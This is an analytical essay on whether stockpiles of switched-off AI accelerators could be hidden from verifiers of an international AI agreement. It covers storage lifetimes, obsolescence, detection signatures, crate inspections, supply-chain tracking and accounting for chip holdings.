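Running accelerators fail quite often. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, it reported 148 unexpected interruptions from faulty accelerators and another 72 from their stacked memory in 54 days. That rate is equivalent to about nine faults a year per hundred accelerators. Many of the chips presumably returned to service after a reset, so the share that failed permanently must be lower.

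Even so, nine faults per hundred a year is far above the one failure per hundred that Malik found for the worst chips in storage. The two figures measure different things on very different hardware, so their ratio can't be used as a safety margin. But they make it likely that an owner would lose fewer accelerators over ten years in a dry box than over ten years in a data centre.

Electronics often fail early in life because of manufacturing faults that show up only when the part is running, so a chip stored straight from the factory may still fail soon after it is switched on. A careful owner would run new accelerators for a few days before storing them, while the seller would still replace the bad ones.

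### Falling behind newer chips

Obsolescence is easier to calculate. If the work new accelerators do per watt grows by a factor of g each year, chips stored for t years do 1/gᵗ as much work as new ones using the same power. If g is 1.6, chips stored for four years would do 1/1.6⁴, or about 15%, as much work as new ones.

Chip specifications suggest that a yearly growth factor of 1.6 is right for some owners and too high for others. NVIDIA rates its A100, introduced in 2020, at 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second and 400 watts, and its B200, introduced in 2024, at about 2,250 trillion and 1,000 watts. The B200 therefore does 2.9 times as much work per watt, which is a growth factor of 1.3 a year. If the B200 does the same job with 8-bit numbers, its speed doubles and the yearly factor rises to 1.55. The gap can be wider for running finished models, where the B200 can use 4-bit numbers.

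| Years in storage | Output per watt against new chips, at 1.3 times a year | At 1.6 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 59% | 39% |
| 4 | 35% | 15% |
| 6 | 21% | 6% |
| 10 | 7% | 1% |

These percentages matter most to someone short of power. A hidden site with 10 megawatts could run about 7,800 H100s in DGX servers. After four years at the faster rate, new chips would do more than six times as much work on the same power.

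An owner with plenty of power has much less reason to replace old chips with more efficient ones. One H100's share of a DGX server draws at most about 1.3 kilowatts, which costs about $900 a year at 8 cents a kilowatt-hour. Chips that did the same work with 15% of the electricity would save about $760 a year for each H100 they replaced, before subtracting the cost of buying them.

The comparison with new chips also assumes that the owner can get them. Under an agreement that limits production, a violator may have only the old stock, but the chips that still work will be as fast as they were when new. If 10,000 H100s could finish a training run in a year today, they could still finish it in a year after a decade in storage, or in somewhat longer if some had broken.

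A training run on stored chips could achieve more after a few years, because algorithms improve. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated that the computing needed to reach a given level of language model performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, chips stored for four years could produce results that would have taken 64 times as many chips when they went into storage. The estimate is uncertain, but even if the halving took 14 months, the multiple would be about 11. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* lists algorithmic progress as one of the core difficulties of verification.

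Old chips might not benefit fully from new methods, since engineers often design these around the memory and number formats of new hardware. An agreement that also restricted AI research would slow algorithmic progress, but that progress would have to stop almost entirely before a stored chip became harmless simply because time had passed. Whether a stock becomes less dangerous with age therefore depends on what it is compared with. It falls behind a rival with new chips and the same algorithms, but better algorithms bring it closer to any fixed level of capability.

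### Old chips that people still pay for

Large cloud companies say they still find old accelerators worth running. Matt Garman, chief executive of Amazon's cloud business AWS, said it has never retired a server with A100s, according to the Russian trade site ServerNews. He attributed this mainly to demand exceeding supply. Google's Amin Vahdat has said that the company's seven- and eight-year-old accelerators run at full load.

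ServerNews points out that both men may have been trying to calm investors who fear that expensive chips will be worthless in two or three years. Another reason for keeping the A100 was that some customers use it for high-precision scientific calculations that newer AI chips don't handle well, so part of the demand has nothing to do with AI. AWS cut the price of using an A100 by a third in June 2025, but that still leaves it far from worthless, and keeping servers that nobody wants would cost a cloud company money.

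Prices can also rise. By the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, which are similar to H100s but have more memory. That was about three times the price a year earlier, according to one person quoted in CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*.

One person's account of asking prices is weak evidence, but the price it starts from is plausible. *Потребность китайских компаний в H200 в несколько раз выше запасов NVIDIA*, a December 2025 ServerNews article citing Reuters, reported that NVIDIA planned to charge about 1.5 million yuan for an eight-H200 module, around 15% below the grey-market price. That implies a grey-market price of about 1.8 million yuan for the module alone, and a complete server would cost more.

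The rise occurred mostly because American export controls and Chinese import restrictions kept supply short while demand grew, and because Chinese-made alternatives couldn't match the H200. An international agreement that restricted chips could have the same effect, so a hidden stock might gain value while verifiers hoped it was becoming obsolete.

### Keeping the stock ready

A stored accelerator also needs software versions that support it. Its driver, the program through which the operating system controls the chip, has to be compatible with both the operating system and the libraries that AI programs use. Manufacturers eventually stop supporting old chips. For example, NVIDIA's CUDA 13 software, released in 2025, dropped support for the V100, a chip from 2017.

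A chip still works after support for it ends. An owner can store a complete copy of the software, including the firmware and installation files, with the hardware and run it years later on machines cut off from the internet, though expiring licences could prevent this. Running new AI methods on the old software is harder, and programmers may have to adapt the code by hand. A state could pay for that work much more easily than a small group.

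Spare parts are a similar problem. Surplus accelerators can replace failed ones, but a training cluster also needs the switches, cables and optical transceivers that link the servers. An owner who stores only servers may find in eight years that nobody sells compatible network equipment. The owner can avoid this by storing a complete cluster, or by assembling the cluster once before storage to see what is missing.

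Storing chips also ties up money and forgoes income. ServerNews reported a price of about $27,000 for each H200, so 10,000 of them would cost about $270 million, and interest at 8% would come to nearly $22 million a year. The lost income would be much larger. At a rental price of two dollars an hour, a chip in use 70% of the time would bring in about $12,000 a year before costs, almost half its purchase price.

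A company that leaves accelerators in boxes for years is therefore either expecting prices to rise, waiting for a building to house them or permission to use them, or making a bad mistake. But governments keep missiles and ammunition for decades without expecting any income from them, and they could treat a reserve of computing power the same way.

### How many years

For a company competing in an open market, useful life is the first limit on how long to store chips. After five years in storage, they would do about a tenth to a quarter as much work per watt as new ones. The A100 and Google's older chips suggest that accelerators can stay worth running for six to eight years when supply is tight, but those chips earned money throughout. A company would rarely have reason to keep chips idle for anywhere near that long.

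A stored stock would stay worth keeping to a state preparing to break an agreement for a reasonably estimated five to ten years, if better chips remain available elsewhere. The chips would probably still work by then, but they would need too much power and too many old parts to compete with other people's new machines.

If the agreement stopped the production of better chips, obsolescence would mostly stop too, and physical deterioration would become the first limit on how long a stock stays useful. The power supplies would need maintenance after about three years, and the owner would have to replace batteries, seals and other parts later. With that work done, ten to fifteen years in dry storage seems realistic for the accelerators. The upper end is a judgement based on simpler chips, and an undiscovered weakness in stacked memory could lower it. A verifier should not count on such a weakness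 and should treat a boxed accelerator as usable for at least ten years.

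## What a warehouse of switched-off accelerators gives away

Outsiders have ten years to find boxed accelerators if the chips stay usable that long. To find them from a distance, outsiders would have to look for a physical signature such as heat or power draw. Data centres have strong signatures because they need large equipment to bring in electricity and remove heat.

An owner with 100,000 H100s would have about as much computing power as the leading data centres had in mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, which projected that the largest site of 2026 would have 14 times as much. At the speed that Scher and colleagues assume, 100,000 H100s would need less than three hours for the largest training run their draft permits. The chips fill 12,500 eight-chip DGX H100 servers, which draw no power while switched off in a warehouse but up to 10.2 kilowatts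 each when running, or about 128 megawatts in total before counting the cooling.

### Heat, power, cooling, radio and noise

When the servers run, all 128 megawatts leave the building as heat, about as much as 64,000 two-kilowatt room heaters produce. Infrared sensors can detect this heat from above. SynMax, a satellite monitoring company, examined a 50-megawatt building at the Vineland data centre campus that was due to start up in October 2025. Drone pictures from March 2026 showed a finished roof with all its cooling equipment, but in *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures* SynMax judged from thermal data that the building was not operating.

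That is one site, and SynMax has an interest in the method looking good. The analysts could notice the missing heat because they already knew the building was a data centre. Boxed servers cool to the temperature of the warehouse within a day or so, and an analyst looking at the roof would have no reason to expect heat. A large mass of metal slightly slows a building's daily warming and cooling, but the same mass of bottled drinks would slow it far more, since water holds about eight times as much heat per kilogram as steel.

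Electricity use can also reveal a running site. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), an analyst with access to a utility's records would look for a high load that hardly changes between day and night. Most commercial buildings use much less power at night, but smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also have steady loads, and American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States. An owner can also avoid the utility's records by generating power on site.

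The clock in a stored server still runs on a battery. If each clock draws five microamps at three volts, all 12,500 together use less than a fifth of a watt. The warehouse's lights, heating and forklift chargers need far more, perhaps 50 to 100 kilowatts. That is less than a thousandth of what the servers would draw if they were running. Millions of commercial customers in the United States use about as much electricity as the warehouse.

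Epoch AI, which maps large data centres from satellite images, lists cooling equipment, backup generators and substations as their distinguishing features. Cooling equipment is often the easiest to see. A warehouse of boxed chips needs none of the three. Even if the owner installed dehumidifiers or air conditioning, these would prove little, because warehouses that store medicines, paper or food use them too.

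Running chips also emit radio waves, because their circuits switch billions of times a second. Metal cases and thick walls block most of these waves, so a listener would have to get close. A training run's network traffic is also hard to intercept from outside, because the heavy traffic passes between servers in the same building. In a boxed server, only the clock's quartz crystal still oscillates, at 32,768 times a second, as in most wristwatches, and nobody could detect that from outside the building.

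A hidden tracker would make the warehouse easier to find. The Decoder's *Nvidia's H20 AI chips for China stuck in limbo after Beijing ban* mentions earlier reports that the United States was adding tracking chips to AI hardware bound for China. But a tracker in a crate has to run on a battery and send its signal past a lot of metal, and a careful owner would search for one before storing the chips.

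In a working data centre, noise and vibration come from server fans and the compressors that chill water or air. Koopmanschap and Barten regard sound, ground-vibration and radio sensors as tools for confirming a suspicion, because someone has to place them near a suspected site. They think seismic sensors would be especially useful for underground facilities, though the owner could dampen the vibration. Boxed chips have no fans or other moving parts running, so sensors near a warehouse would pick up forklifts and lorries instead.

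### How small a running site can be

By the usual estimate, satellites can reliably find a running site above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. Koopmanschap and Barten attribute this threshold mainly to the cooling equipment, which changes with the size of the site.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling | How ordinary it looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Rows of cooling towers, or large water-cooled chillers | Unusual for a building of about 2,000 m² |
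| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Similar to a hospital, hotel or supermarket |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Packaged air-conditioning units on a 12-metre container | Same type as on 43% of US commercial buildings |

Cooling towers are usually economic only above 5 to 10 megawatts, and they mostly serve very large buildings. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have one, against 3% of the rest. A row of cooling towers beside a small building is therefore a good clue, but a site with 1,000 chips doesn't need them and can't be detected this way.

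The evidence for the 10-megawatt limit comes from a classifier that Joshua Clymer built in 2025 to decide whether a satellite image shows a data centre. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it recognised every data centre in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed every one below. It missed only four, with capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts, and one of them was a small university cluster.

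The sample includes only four small sites, the largest well under 10 megawatts, so the results would look the same if the true limit were 4 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten do not give the number of large sites. If there were 20, a perfect score would still be compatible with a true miss rate of up to 14% (at 95% confidence), and if there were 100, up to 3%.

They also give no false-alarm rate. If the classifier wrongly flagged one ordinary building in a thousand, it would produce 5,000 false leads in a country with five million commercial buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their limit rests on this single analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

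Recognising a data centre in a picture is also easier than finding one. Epoch AI relies heavily on news, permits and existing databases to decide where to look. It warns, in a passage quoted in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, that some sites are too obscure to appear in any of these, and that the many data centres under 100 megawatts could add up to a significant amount of computing power. By Koopmanschap and Barten's count, Epoch AI has located facilities that house 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. It searched only for large facilities, so a wider search would find more.

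All this assumes that the owner isn't trying to hide the chips. If the owner is, Koopmanschap and Barten think secret operating sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents can't be ruled out, though they consider the upper end difficult to conceal. An owner could also divide the chips among several smaller sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* predicts that advances in distributed training will let many data centres effectively act as one, and gives this as one reason not to rely on finding secret data centres.

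These limits are limits on power. The number of chips matters only because each running H100 needs about a kilowatt, so 10,000 of them need about 10 megawatts. Boxed H100s need no power, however many there are. A running site becomes easier to find as it grows, but a warehouse with 100,000 boxed H100s gives off no more heat than one with 100, though it takes up more room.

### Finding room for 12,500 servers

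The stock's weight and volume can be estimated from those of one package. A DGX H100 weighs 130 kilograms, and 40 kilograms is a reasonable allowance for its pallet and packing. The package dimensions of the newer DGX B300 (1.07 by 0.71 by 1.18 metres) are a reasonable substitute for those of the H100. The floor area below assumes that each package counts as one pallet and rests on its 0.71 by 1.18 metre side.

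| | One package | 12,500 packages |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | 170 kg | 2,125 tonnes |
| Volume | 0.9 m³ | about 11,200 m³ |
| Floor area in a single layer | 0.84 m² | about 10,500 m² |

The packages would cover about one and a half football pitches in a single layer. On shelves four levels high, they would need about 2,600 square metres, or roughly 5,200 if the aisles take up as much space as the shelves. Many ordinary warehouses are larger. Their floors could probably bear the weight too, since four levels of packages come to about 800 kilograms per square metre of shelving and industrial warehouse floors commonly carry several tonnes.

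A standard European lorry trailer is about 13.6 metres long and 2.45 metres wide inside. It holds 38 packages in a single layer, with 2 across and 19 along its length. Together they weigh about 6.5 tonnes, and such a lorry can carry about 24, so floor space limits the load. The whole stock needs 329 lorry loads, or about half as many if the packages can safely be stacked two high.

Delivering 329 loads over a year of 250 working days takes between one and two lorries a day. Filling the warehouse in one working week would take 66 a day, and somebody might notice the queue. Even then, satellite images would show only lorries at a warehouse, which is normal. Traffic is informative mainly when an observer already knows what one of the lorries is carrying, for instance by following it from a server factory.

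Eight-chip servers are also a bulky way to store computing power. About 610 GB200 racks, whose chips each do about 2.3 times as much 16-bit arithmetic as an H100, would provide the same computing power and weigh about 830 tonnes before packing. Bare modules take up much less space. If we roughly allow three kilograms and ten litres for each one, including protective packing, 100,000 of them weigh 300 tonnes and fit into about 15 lorries.

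Dividing the stock among several warehouses makes each part less noticeable. Ten warehouses would each hold 1,250 servers and receive 33 lorries, but they would require more leases and more people would know about the stock. Size is almost no help in detecting a stock at the threshold of 16 H100-equivalents in the draft by Scher and colleagues, because three packed DGX servers weigh about half a tonne and fit in a delivery van.

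Security is harder to hide. ServerNews reported a price of $27,000 for an H200, and at that price 100,000 similar accelerators would be worth about $2.7 billion. Few private owners would leave that much hardware lightly protected, and insurers would probably require fences, cameras and guards. Warehouses full of phones, medicines or cigarettes have these too, so heavy security narrows the search but doesn't prove that a building holds chips. A government could store the chips in a military depot, where guards attract no attention. Security is therefore less useful for finding a government's stock, which is more worrying than a company's.

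The building, the traffic and the guards look much the same whatever is in the boxes, but they could help an investigator who has some other reason to suspect a particular warehouse. The signs of a running site start to appear once workers begin moving the servers into a building with enough power to run them.

### Why nuclear material is different

Unlike switched-off chips, uranium and plutonium emit radiation in storage, and it is often specific enough to identify the material. Uranium-235, the kind that bombs need, emits gamma rays of 186 thousand electronvolts, which an inspector can recognise with a portable detector. Plutonium-240 emits about a thousand neutrons per second per gram. Plutonium also stays slightly warm, giving off roughly two watts of heat per kilogram.

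This radiation doesn't travel far enough to reveal a secret store from across a country. The IAEA treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough to make a bomb. If 6% of it is plutonium-240, as in typical weapons material, it emits about half a million neutrons a second. Ten metres away, this comes to about 0.04 neutrons per square centimetre per second, a few times the natural background. At 100 metres the signal is a hundred times weaker and is lost in the background.

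Uranium is easier to hide, because five millimetres of lead stops more than 99% of those gamma rays. So radiation mainly helps an inspector who is already next to the container. The inspector can hold a detector against a sealed drum and check that it contains roughly what the owner declared.

Switched-off accelerators emit nothing like the radiation that inspectors can detect from nuclear material at close range. They are made of the same materials as other electronics, so no passive detector can distinguish a crate of H100s from a crate of ordinary office servers. They do take up far more space than nuclear material. Eight kilograms of plutonium has a volume of less than half a litre, whereas a stock of 100,000 H100s fills a warehouse, though it looks like ordinary freight.

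### At the crate

An inspector who knows the address and has permission to enter can learn a lot in an afternoon, though the labels on the crates aren't much use. According to the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, most of the Chinese chip sellers interviewed in press reports used simple tricks to avoid detection, such as relabelling shipments as tea or toys (CNAS, 2025). Weighing the lorry might not expose a false label, because a packed DGX server has an average density of about 190 kilograms per cubic metre, which is not unusual for boxed consumer goods.

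An inspector can learn much more by opening the crate. The server is labeled with its model name and serial number, and the modules inside have their own numbers. If the manufacturer has supplied a list, the inspector can find out who bought the machine. Otherwise, the serial number shows only that the machine exists. Labels can also be copied or moved between servers, so the inspector should check that the numbers on the parts belong together.

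If the owner objects to opening the crates, inspectors could X-ray them instead. Customs scanners can already image a whole lorry, and the dense, repeating pattern of servers should look very different from cargo such as tea. The scanners would probably have trouble telling an H100 server from an H200 server, because their layouts are very similar. An X-ray taken close to a single module would show more detail, including the large processor and the stacks of memory beside it, and an inspector could compare it with an image of a genuine module. Electronics laboratories use the same method to catch counterfeit chips. Police forces also train dogs to find hidden phones and memory cards by smell, so a dog might be able to tell servers from cargo such as toys, though not one kind of server from another.

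To prove that a module works, the inspector has to switch it on. An air-cooled server needs about 10 kilowatts, which a mobile generator can supply. Software can then read the identity of each accelerator and run a short calculation on it. Inspectors could not easily do this with a liquid-cooled rack in an ordinary warehouse.

Inspectors can check a large declared stock by opening a random sample of crates. Suppose an owner with 12,500 crates has secretly emptied 1% of them, removing 125 servers with 1,000 chips in total. Each crate sampled has a 99% chance of not being empty, so the chance of finding no empty crates in a sample of *n* is about 0.99ⁿ. For 300 crates, that chance is 5%. At 15 minutes per crate, the inspection takes about 75 hours of work.

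Small diversions are much harder to catch. If the owner emptied only 13 crates, which together held just over 100 chips, the inspectors would have to open about 2,600 crates to have the same 95% chance of finding one of them. Quickly weighing every crate would help, because the owner would then have to replace the chips with something equally heavy.

An undeclared stock is easier to expose once inspectors reach it, because a single crate of accelerators is enough to prove it exists. The hard part is finding the right building, and measurements taken at the crate don't help with that.

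### Amazon's racks

In October 2026, Business Insider reported that Amazon was keeping finished NVIDIA racks in intermediate warehouses because some of its data centres had floor space for them but no power to run them. The reporters had seen internal emails from August and spoken to people with direct knowledge of the matter, according to Infobae's *Amazon guarda en depósitos servidores de IA por USD 5.000 millones* (2026).

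The racks were there because Amazon had changed how it buys them. According to TechRadar's *The gaming GPU shortage might be happening for a reason*, Amazon used to pay for a rack only once it was installed in a data centre. Under a new process called Early Rack Receipt, it now takes ownership before the site is ready, which helps it secure scarce hardware. Its cloud business expected to receive about $5 billion worth of GB300 racks in August and about $3 billion more each month for the foreseeable future. One team reportedly had no "clear forecasted path" for getting its incoming racks into data centres.

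Amazon rejected the claim that it had no overall plan. A spokesperson called it "best business practice" to keep finished hardware near where it will be installed, and said the company had systems to track it, according to IBTimes UK's *Amazon Is Buying Billions in AI Chips It Can't Turn On*.

According to Báo Mới's *Amazon mua máy chủ AI hàng tỷ USD*, the $5 billion was the value of the racks Amazon expected to receive, not necessarily of those in storage. The article also says that the number of racks in storage, their value and how long they would stay there have not been made public. Some may have gone straight into operation.

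At an assumed price of $4 million per rack, $5 billion would buy roughly 1,250 racks with 90,000 accelerators. Each rack can draw up to 142 kilowatts, according to NVIDIA documentation cited by IBTimes UK, so all of them together could draw about 178 megawatts. If a tenth of the accelerators were in storage, those 9,000 would equal about 20,000 H100s, assuming each is about as fast as a B200. A running site with that much computing power would be about twice the size that Clymer's classifier reliably recognised.

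None of these accounts mentions anyone spotting the racks from outside. The public learned of them from documents and insiders, about two months after the emails. We would expect this if stored chips have almost no physical signature, but it's weak evidence, because there is no sign that anyone was using satellites to look for Amazon's warehouses. A determined search might have found the warehouses, especially if it started by tracking the suppliers' lorries or checking land that Amazon is known to lease.

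Estimates for the whole industry are even less certain. According to Infobae, Ed Zitron, a writer and critic of the AI boom, estimated that chips in storage or without power are worth $200 billion to $300 billion. His figure combines boxed chips with chips that are installed but switched off, and outsiders have no measurements to check either part.

The reasons for keeping such stocks are likely to last, though. Singh (2026) reports in *What are dark GPUs* that Morgan Stanley expects American data centre developers to be short of 32 gigawatts of power through 2028. If companies routinely store accelerators while they wait for electricity, inspectors who find a full warehouse will learn little about its owner's intentions. They would still have to find out whether the owner had declared it.

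### The stock in Hong Kong

A November 2026 Reuters report, carried by CNA, described a much larger stock of about 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong. They were awaiting shipment to mainland China because Beijing was withholding approval for large-scale imports. The figure came from two unnamed people familiar with the matter, and nobody had reported it before. NVIDIA did not respond to a request for comment.

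An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, so this is about 600,000 H100-equivalents, six times the stock in the worked example. If all the chips were in eight-chip servers, the 75,000 servers would weigh about 12,750 tonnes packed and draw about 765 megawatts when running. A site drawing that much power would be among the largest data centres in the world and almost impossible to hide.

The stock is much less remarkable as boxed cargo. Hong Kong's airport handles close to five million tonnes of cargo a year, or about 13,500 tonnes a day. The 600,000 chips would weigh less than one day's cargo even as complete servers, though the report doesn't make clear whether they are in servers. As bare modules, they would weigh about 1,800 tonnes, based on the allowance used earlier.

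The case also shows how hard it is to check such a number. The total came from two people, and an outsider who doubts it has nothing to measure. Part of the stock has also moved. Several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s in recent months, and smaller quantities had gone through intermediaries, so an outsider would need to know about every shipment to count the chips.

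An earlier case suggests some caution about headline figures. In August 2025, The Decoder reported that 700,000 H20s, a weaker NVIDIA chip made for the Chinese market, were idle after Beijing told companies to stop buying them. The same article described thousands of finished dies, the bare pieces of silicon, unused at the packaging company Amkor. A die without its package and memory isn't yet an accelerator, so far fewer chips may have been ready to use than had been promised to customers.

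Amazon wanted to use its racks as soon as it had the electricity, and the chips in Hong Kong were waiting for permission to cross a border. None of the owners are reported to have been hiding chips from a verifier. Many people, including suppliers, hauliers, warehouse staff and customers, had ordinary business reasons to know about both stocks. A government preparing to break an agreement would tell fewer people and punish those who talked. The two cases also can't show how often a stock stays secret, because a stock that nobody leaked would not be in the news.

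Governments can also know more than the public. Under the American export terms announced in December 2025, each H200 bound for China had to go through the United States for inspection, with a 25% import duty, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*. If the chips in Hong Kong took that route, American officials could have counted them from customs forms, without looking for a warehouse, long before Reuters published its figure.

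## Why verification effort moves to the moment of acquisition

When chips have to pass through one customs inspection, officials can count them without knowing where they will end up. People who design AI agreements want more checkpoints like this and look for them early in a chip's life, when few companies handle it.

According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, the processors that do an accelerator's calculations. It also dominates CoWoS, the packaging method that joins a processor to its memory, and no alternative comes close in scale. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) stacked beside the processor. Scher and colleagues add that most AI chips use versions of TSMC's five-nanometre process, which probably runs in only two or three plants.

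After packaging, the chips spread out quickly. Some customers buy directly from a designer such as NVIDIA, some from server builders such as Dell or Supermicro, and some through distributors (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*). The few major distributors mostly supply resellers, which are smaller, more numerous firms scattered around the world.

Suppose a country has 100,000 buildings that could each hold 12,500 boxed servers, and one of them does. Inspectors who visit 1,000 buildings a year at random have a 1% chance of finding it each year. If the same inspectors worked at the packaging plants instead, nearly every new accelerator would go past them. Intelligence tips would improve the odds of finding the building, but no one can plan when they will arrive.

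### From wafer to first delivery

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) set out the basic design for tracking chips from the factory to their final owner. A factory prints chips on wafers, silicon discs 30 centimetres across, and other plants cut the wafers into dies and package them. Monitors would count the factories' output and follow it from one holder to the next. If wafers or dies went missing, the most recent holder would be responsible. When a finished chip reached its final owner, its unique identifier would go into a directory of owners that all sides trust.

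Scher and colleagues would monitor the making of memory and logic chips, then testing, packaging and assembly. Avellar and Grunewald list the documents that accompany an export. Together these give a chain of records something like this:

| Step | What the company records | What inspectors can compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | HBM stacks shipped, by customer | Stacks that the packaging plant received |
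| Fabrication | Wafers started and finished, by chip design | Materials bought, readings from the machines |
| Cutting and testing | Working and rejected dies per wafer | Earlier yields, rejects awaiting destruction |
| Packaging | Dies and stacks used, accelerators finished | Shipments from the factory and the memory maker |
| Server assembly | Serial numbers of each accelerator and its server | Accelerators received |
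| Sale and shipping | Buyer, quantity, invoice, licence, air waybill or bill of lading | The carrier's tracking data |
| First delivery | Serial numbers, address, warehouse receiving report | The seller's list |

The comparisons matter because a company could otherwise hide chips by misreporting its own figures. About 60 H100-sized dies fit on one wafer, so 10,000 wafers hold about 600,000 dies, some of which don't work. If the real yield (the share that works) is 75% and the factory reports 73%, about 12,000 working dies appear in no record. Inspectors would struggle to prove that a yield reported two percentage points too low was false, because yields vary anyway.

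But a die is useless without memory, and each H100 needs five working HBM stacks. To finish the hidden chips, somebody would have to get 60,000 stacks from one of the three companies that make them and run 12,000 extra units through a packaging line. The memory maker and the packager would also have to falsify their own records.

Rejected dies also need watching, because a worker could mark good dies as faulty and take them out as scrap. Baker suggests that inspectors attend the destruction of chips or leave cameras running.

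Verification is weakest at the sale, where a seller can record the quantity correctly and still have the wrong buyer. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), an estimate of chip smuggling to China, describes a case in which American prosecutors accuse Supermicro employees of sending $2.5 billion worth of NVIDIA chips to a front company, which passed them on towards China. According to the indictment, that company couldn't have stored or used so many servers. Inspecting its premises before the first large shipment might have raised doubts.

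Avellar and Grunewald rate checks on export documents as low in effectiveness. People can forge papers and hide behind shell companies, so the checks work mainly against evaders of low to moderate skill. They suggest that sellers also run stricter checks, before export, on who customers are and who owns them. They also suggest tracing only a random sample of chips, and only through direct sales, because following every chip through resellers in several countries isn't feasible.

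American law gives sellers limited reason to do more. NVIDIA and the server builders aren't liable for what happens after a resale unless they know the reseller plans to divert the chips, though they can't ignore warning signs. Shavit's rule would be stricter, because a holder would stay responsible for the chips until the next holder took over.

This qualifies the argument's fourth premise, that records are most reliable at acquisition. Records are reliable for how many chips left the factory, but much less reliable for who actually received them.

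### Where the proposals start counting

Six of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would track chip production, but only three would inspect the factories.

Baker's scheme begins a step before Shavit's, with the machines that make the chips. States would declare these machines as well as the chips. Instruments on the machines or their power supply would measure output, inspectors would look for secret rooms, and monitors at the gates would check what left. Inspectors would also track the factory's purchases, since a plant that buys materials for more chips than it reports could be hiding some of its output. Baker describes the scheme to show that methods from nuclear arms control could work for chips, but he doesn't recommend it as policy.

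In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart propose that companies in key parts of the supply chain register their production facilities with a central verifier, preferably after a thorough study of which companies are bottlenecks. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah and colleagues (2025) propose registering every high-performance AI chip when it is made, in a central registry that would record each chip's owner, transfers, location and declared purpose. They warn that without credible checks such a system could become symbolic.

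The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues goes further by requiring a plant to stop making AI chips whenever monitors can't track its output. Members would give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips, and sales between members would normally be allowed. Transfers of chip-making equipment would need a consensus of the treaty's Executive Council, which would at first consist of the United States and China. The equipment rules are stricter because a chip is typically useful for only a few years, while a factory can keep producing. The Council could also cap yearly production to prevent stockpiling.

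Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if all new chips enter monitored facilities, verifiers need to search for hidden capacity only when a state joins the agreement, because the state cannot add to its hidden stock afterwards.

This follows only if no chips are diverted later, either from a monitored facility or on the way to one. Koopmanschap and Barten admit that thefts in transit get easier as the number of chips needed for a violation falls. They also assume that each country's enforcement works, and leave open how the United States and China would check each other's. A search at entry may also take a long time. Boxed accelerators can stay usable for at least ten years, so a warehouse that inspectors miss in the first year could still hold usable chips in the ninth.

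### Iran's procurement channel

The 2015 nuclear deal controlled acquisition by requiring Iran to route a wide range of nuclear-related dealings with other countries, including equipment imports and training, through a monitored procurement channel. Each dealing required notice to the UN Security Council and its approval, which the Council handled mostly through a commission. Baker considers this channel the deal's only new monitoring mechanism, since the others mostly applied existing methods more often or in more places.

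Much nuclear equipment also has innocent uses: a pump or a roll of carbon fibre might be for an ordinary factory or for a centrifuge, the machine that enriches uranium. Because the channel made any purchase without the required approval a violation in itself, inspectors who discovered a secret purchase would not have had to work out what it was for. A rule for accelerators could work the same way. Buying one outside the recorded route would break the agreement even if it never left its box, so nobody would have to prove what the owner meant to do with it.

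The channel couldn't cover what Iran already had or could make for itself, so the deal also let the IAEA monitor Iran's uranium mines and mills and the places where it made centrifuges and stored surplus ones. A chip agreement would need similar additions.

The politics were also easier in one respect, because Iran accepted the channel in return for relief from sanctions, and the countries that approved its purchases didn't have to submit their own. The United States and China would each have to accept such a channel for their own purchases. According to Baker, the parties complied with the deal for years before they abandoned it.

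### Working out what a state should have

With acquisitions on record, a verifier can calculate how many chips a state should hold:

expected holdings = opening stock + acquisitions − exports − verified retirements

The verifier subtracts verified retirements from acquisitions and compares the result with what the state declares and what inspectors find. Acquisitions include chips from the state's own factories as well as imports. Verified retirements are chips that an owner has destroyed under inspection.

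A simple balance of this kind has already revealed a gap at one company. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud provider, imported at least 136,000 NVIDIA chips in about three years, according to press reports that Epoch AI quotes. NVIDIA found about 86,000 at its sites. The suspicion is that the other 50,000 went to China, but they could also have been in transit or in a warehouse, and subtraction alone can't show which.

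For a whole country, each number in the equation has an error. Suppose a state's figures look like this, with each error given as a standard deviation:

| | Chips | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | 2,000,000 | 100,000 (5%) |
| Acquisitions | 500,000 | 5,000 (1%) |
| Exports | 50,000 | 500 (1%) |
| Verified retirements | 100,000 | 1,000 (1%) |
| Expected holdings | 2,350,000 | about 100,100 |

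If the errors are independent, the total error is the square root of the sum of their squares, so the error in the opening stock accounts for nearly all of it. A verifier willing to accuse one honest state in twenty would raise the alarm only when about 165,000 chips appeared to be missing. A state that hid 100,000 chips would then have about a one in four chance of triggering the alarm. For that chance to reach 95%, it would have to hide about 330,000.

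Counting acquisitions perfectly would reduce the total error by only about 125 chips. Halving the error in the opening stock would cut the total error to about 50,000. So in the first year, an extra hour of inspection is better spent on the opening stock than at the point of sale, contrary to the argument's conclusion.

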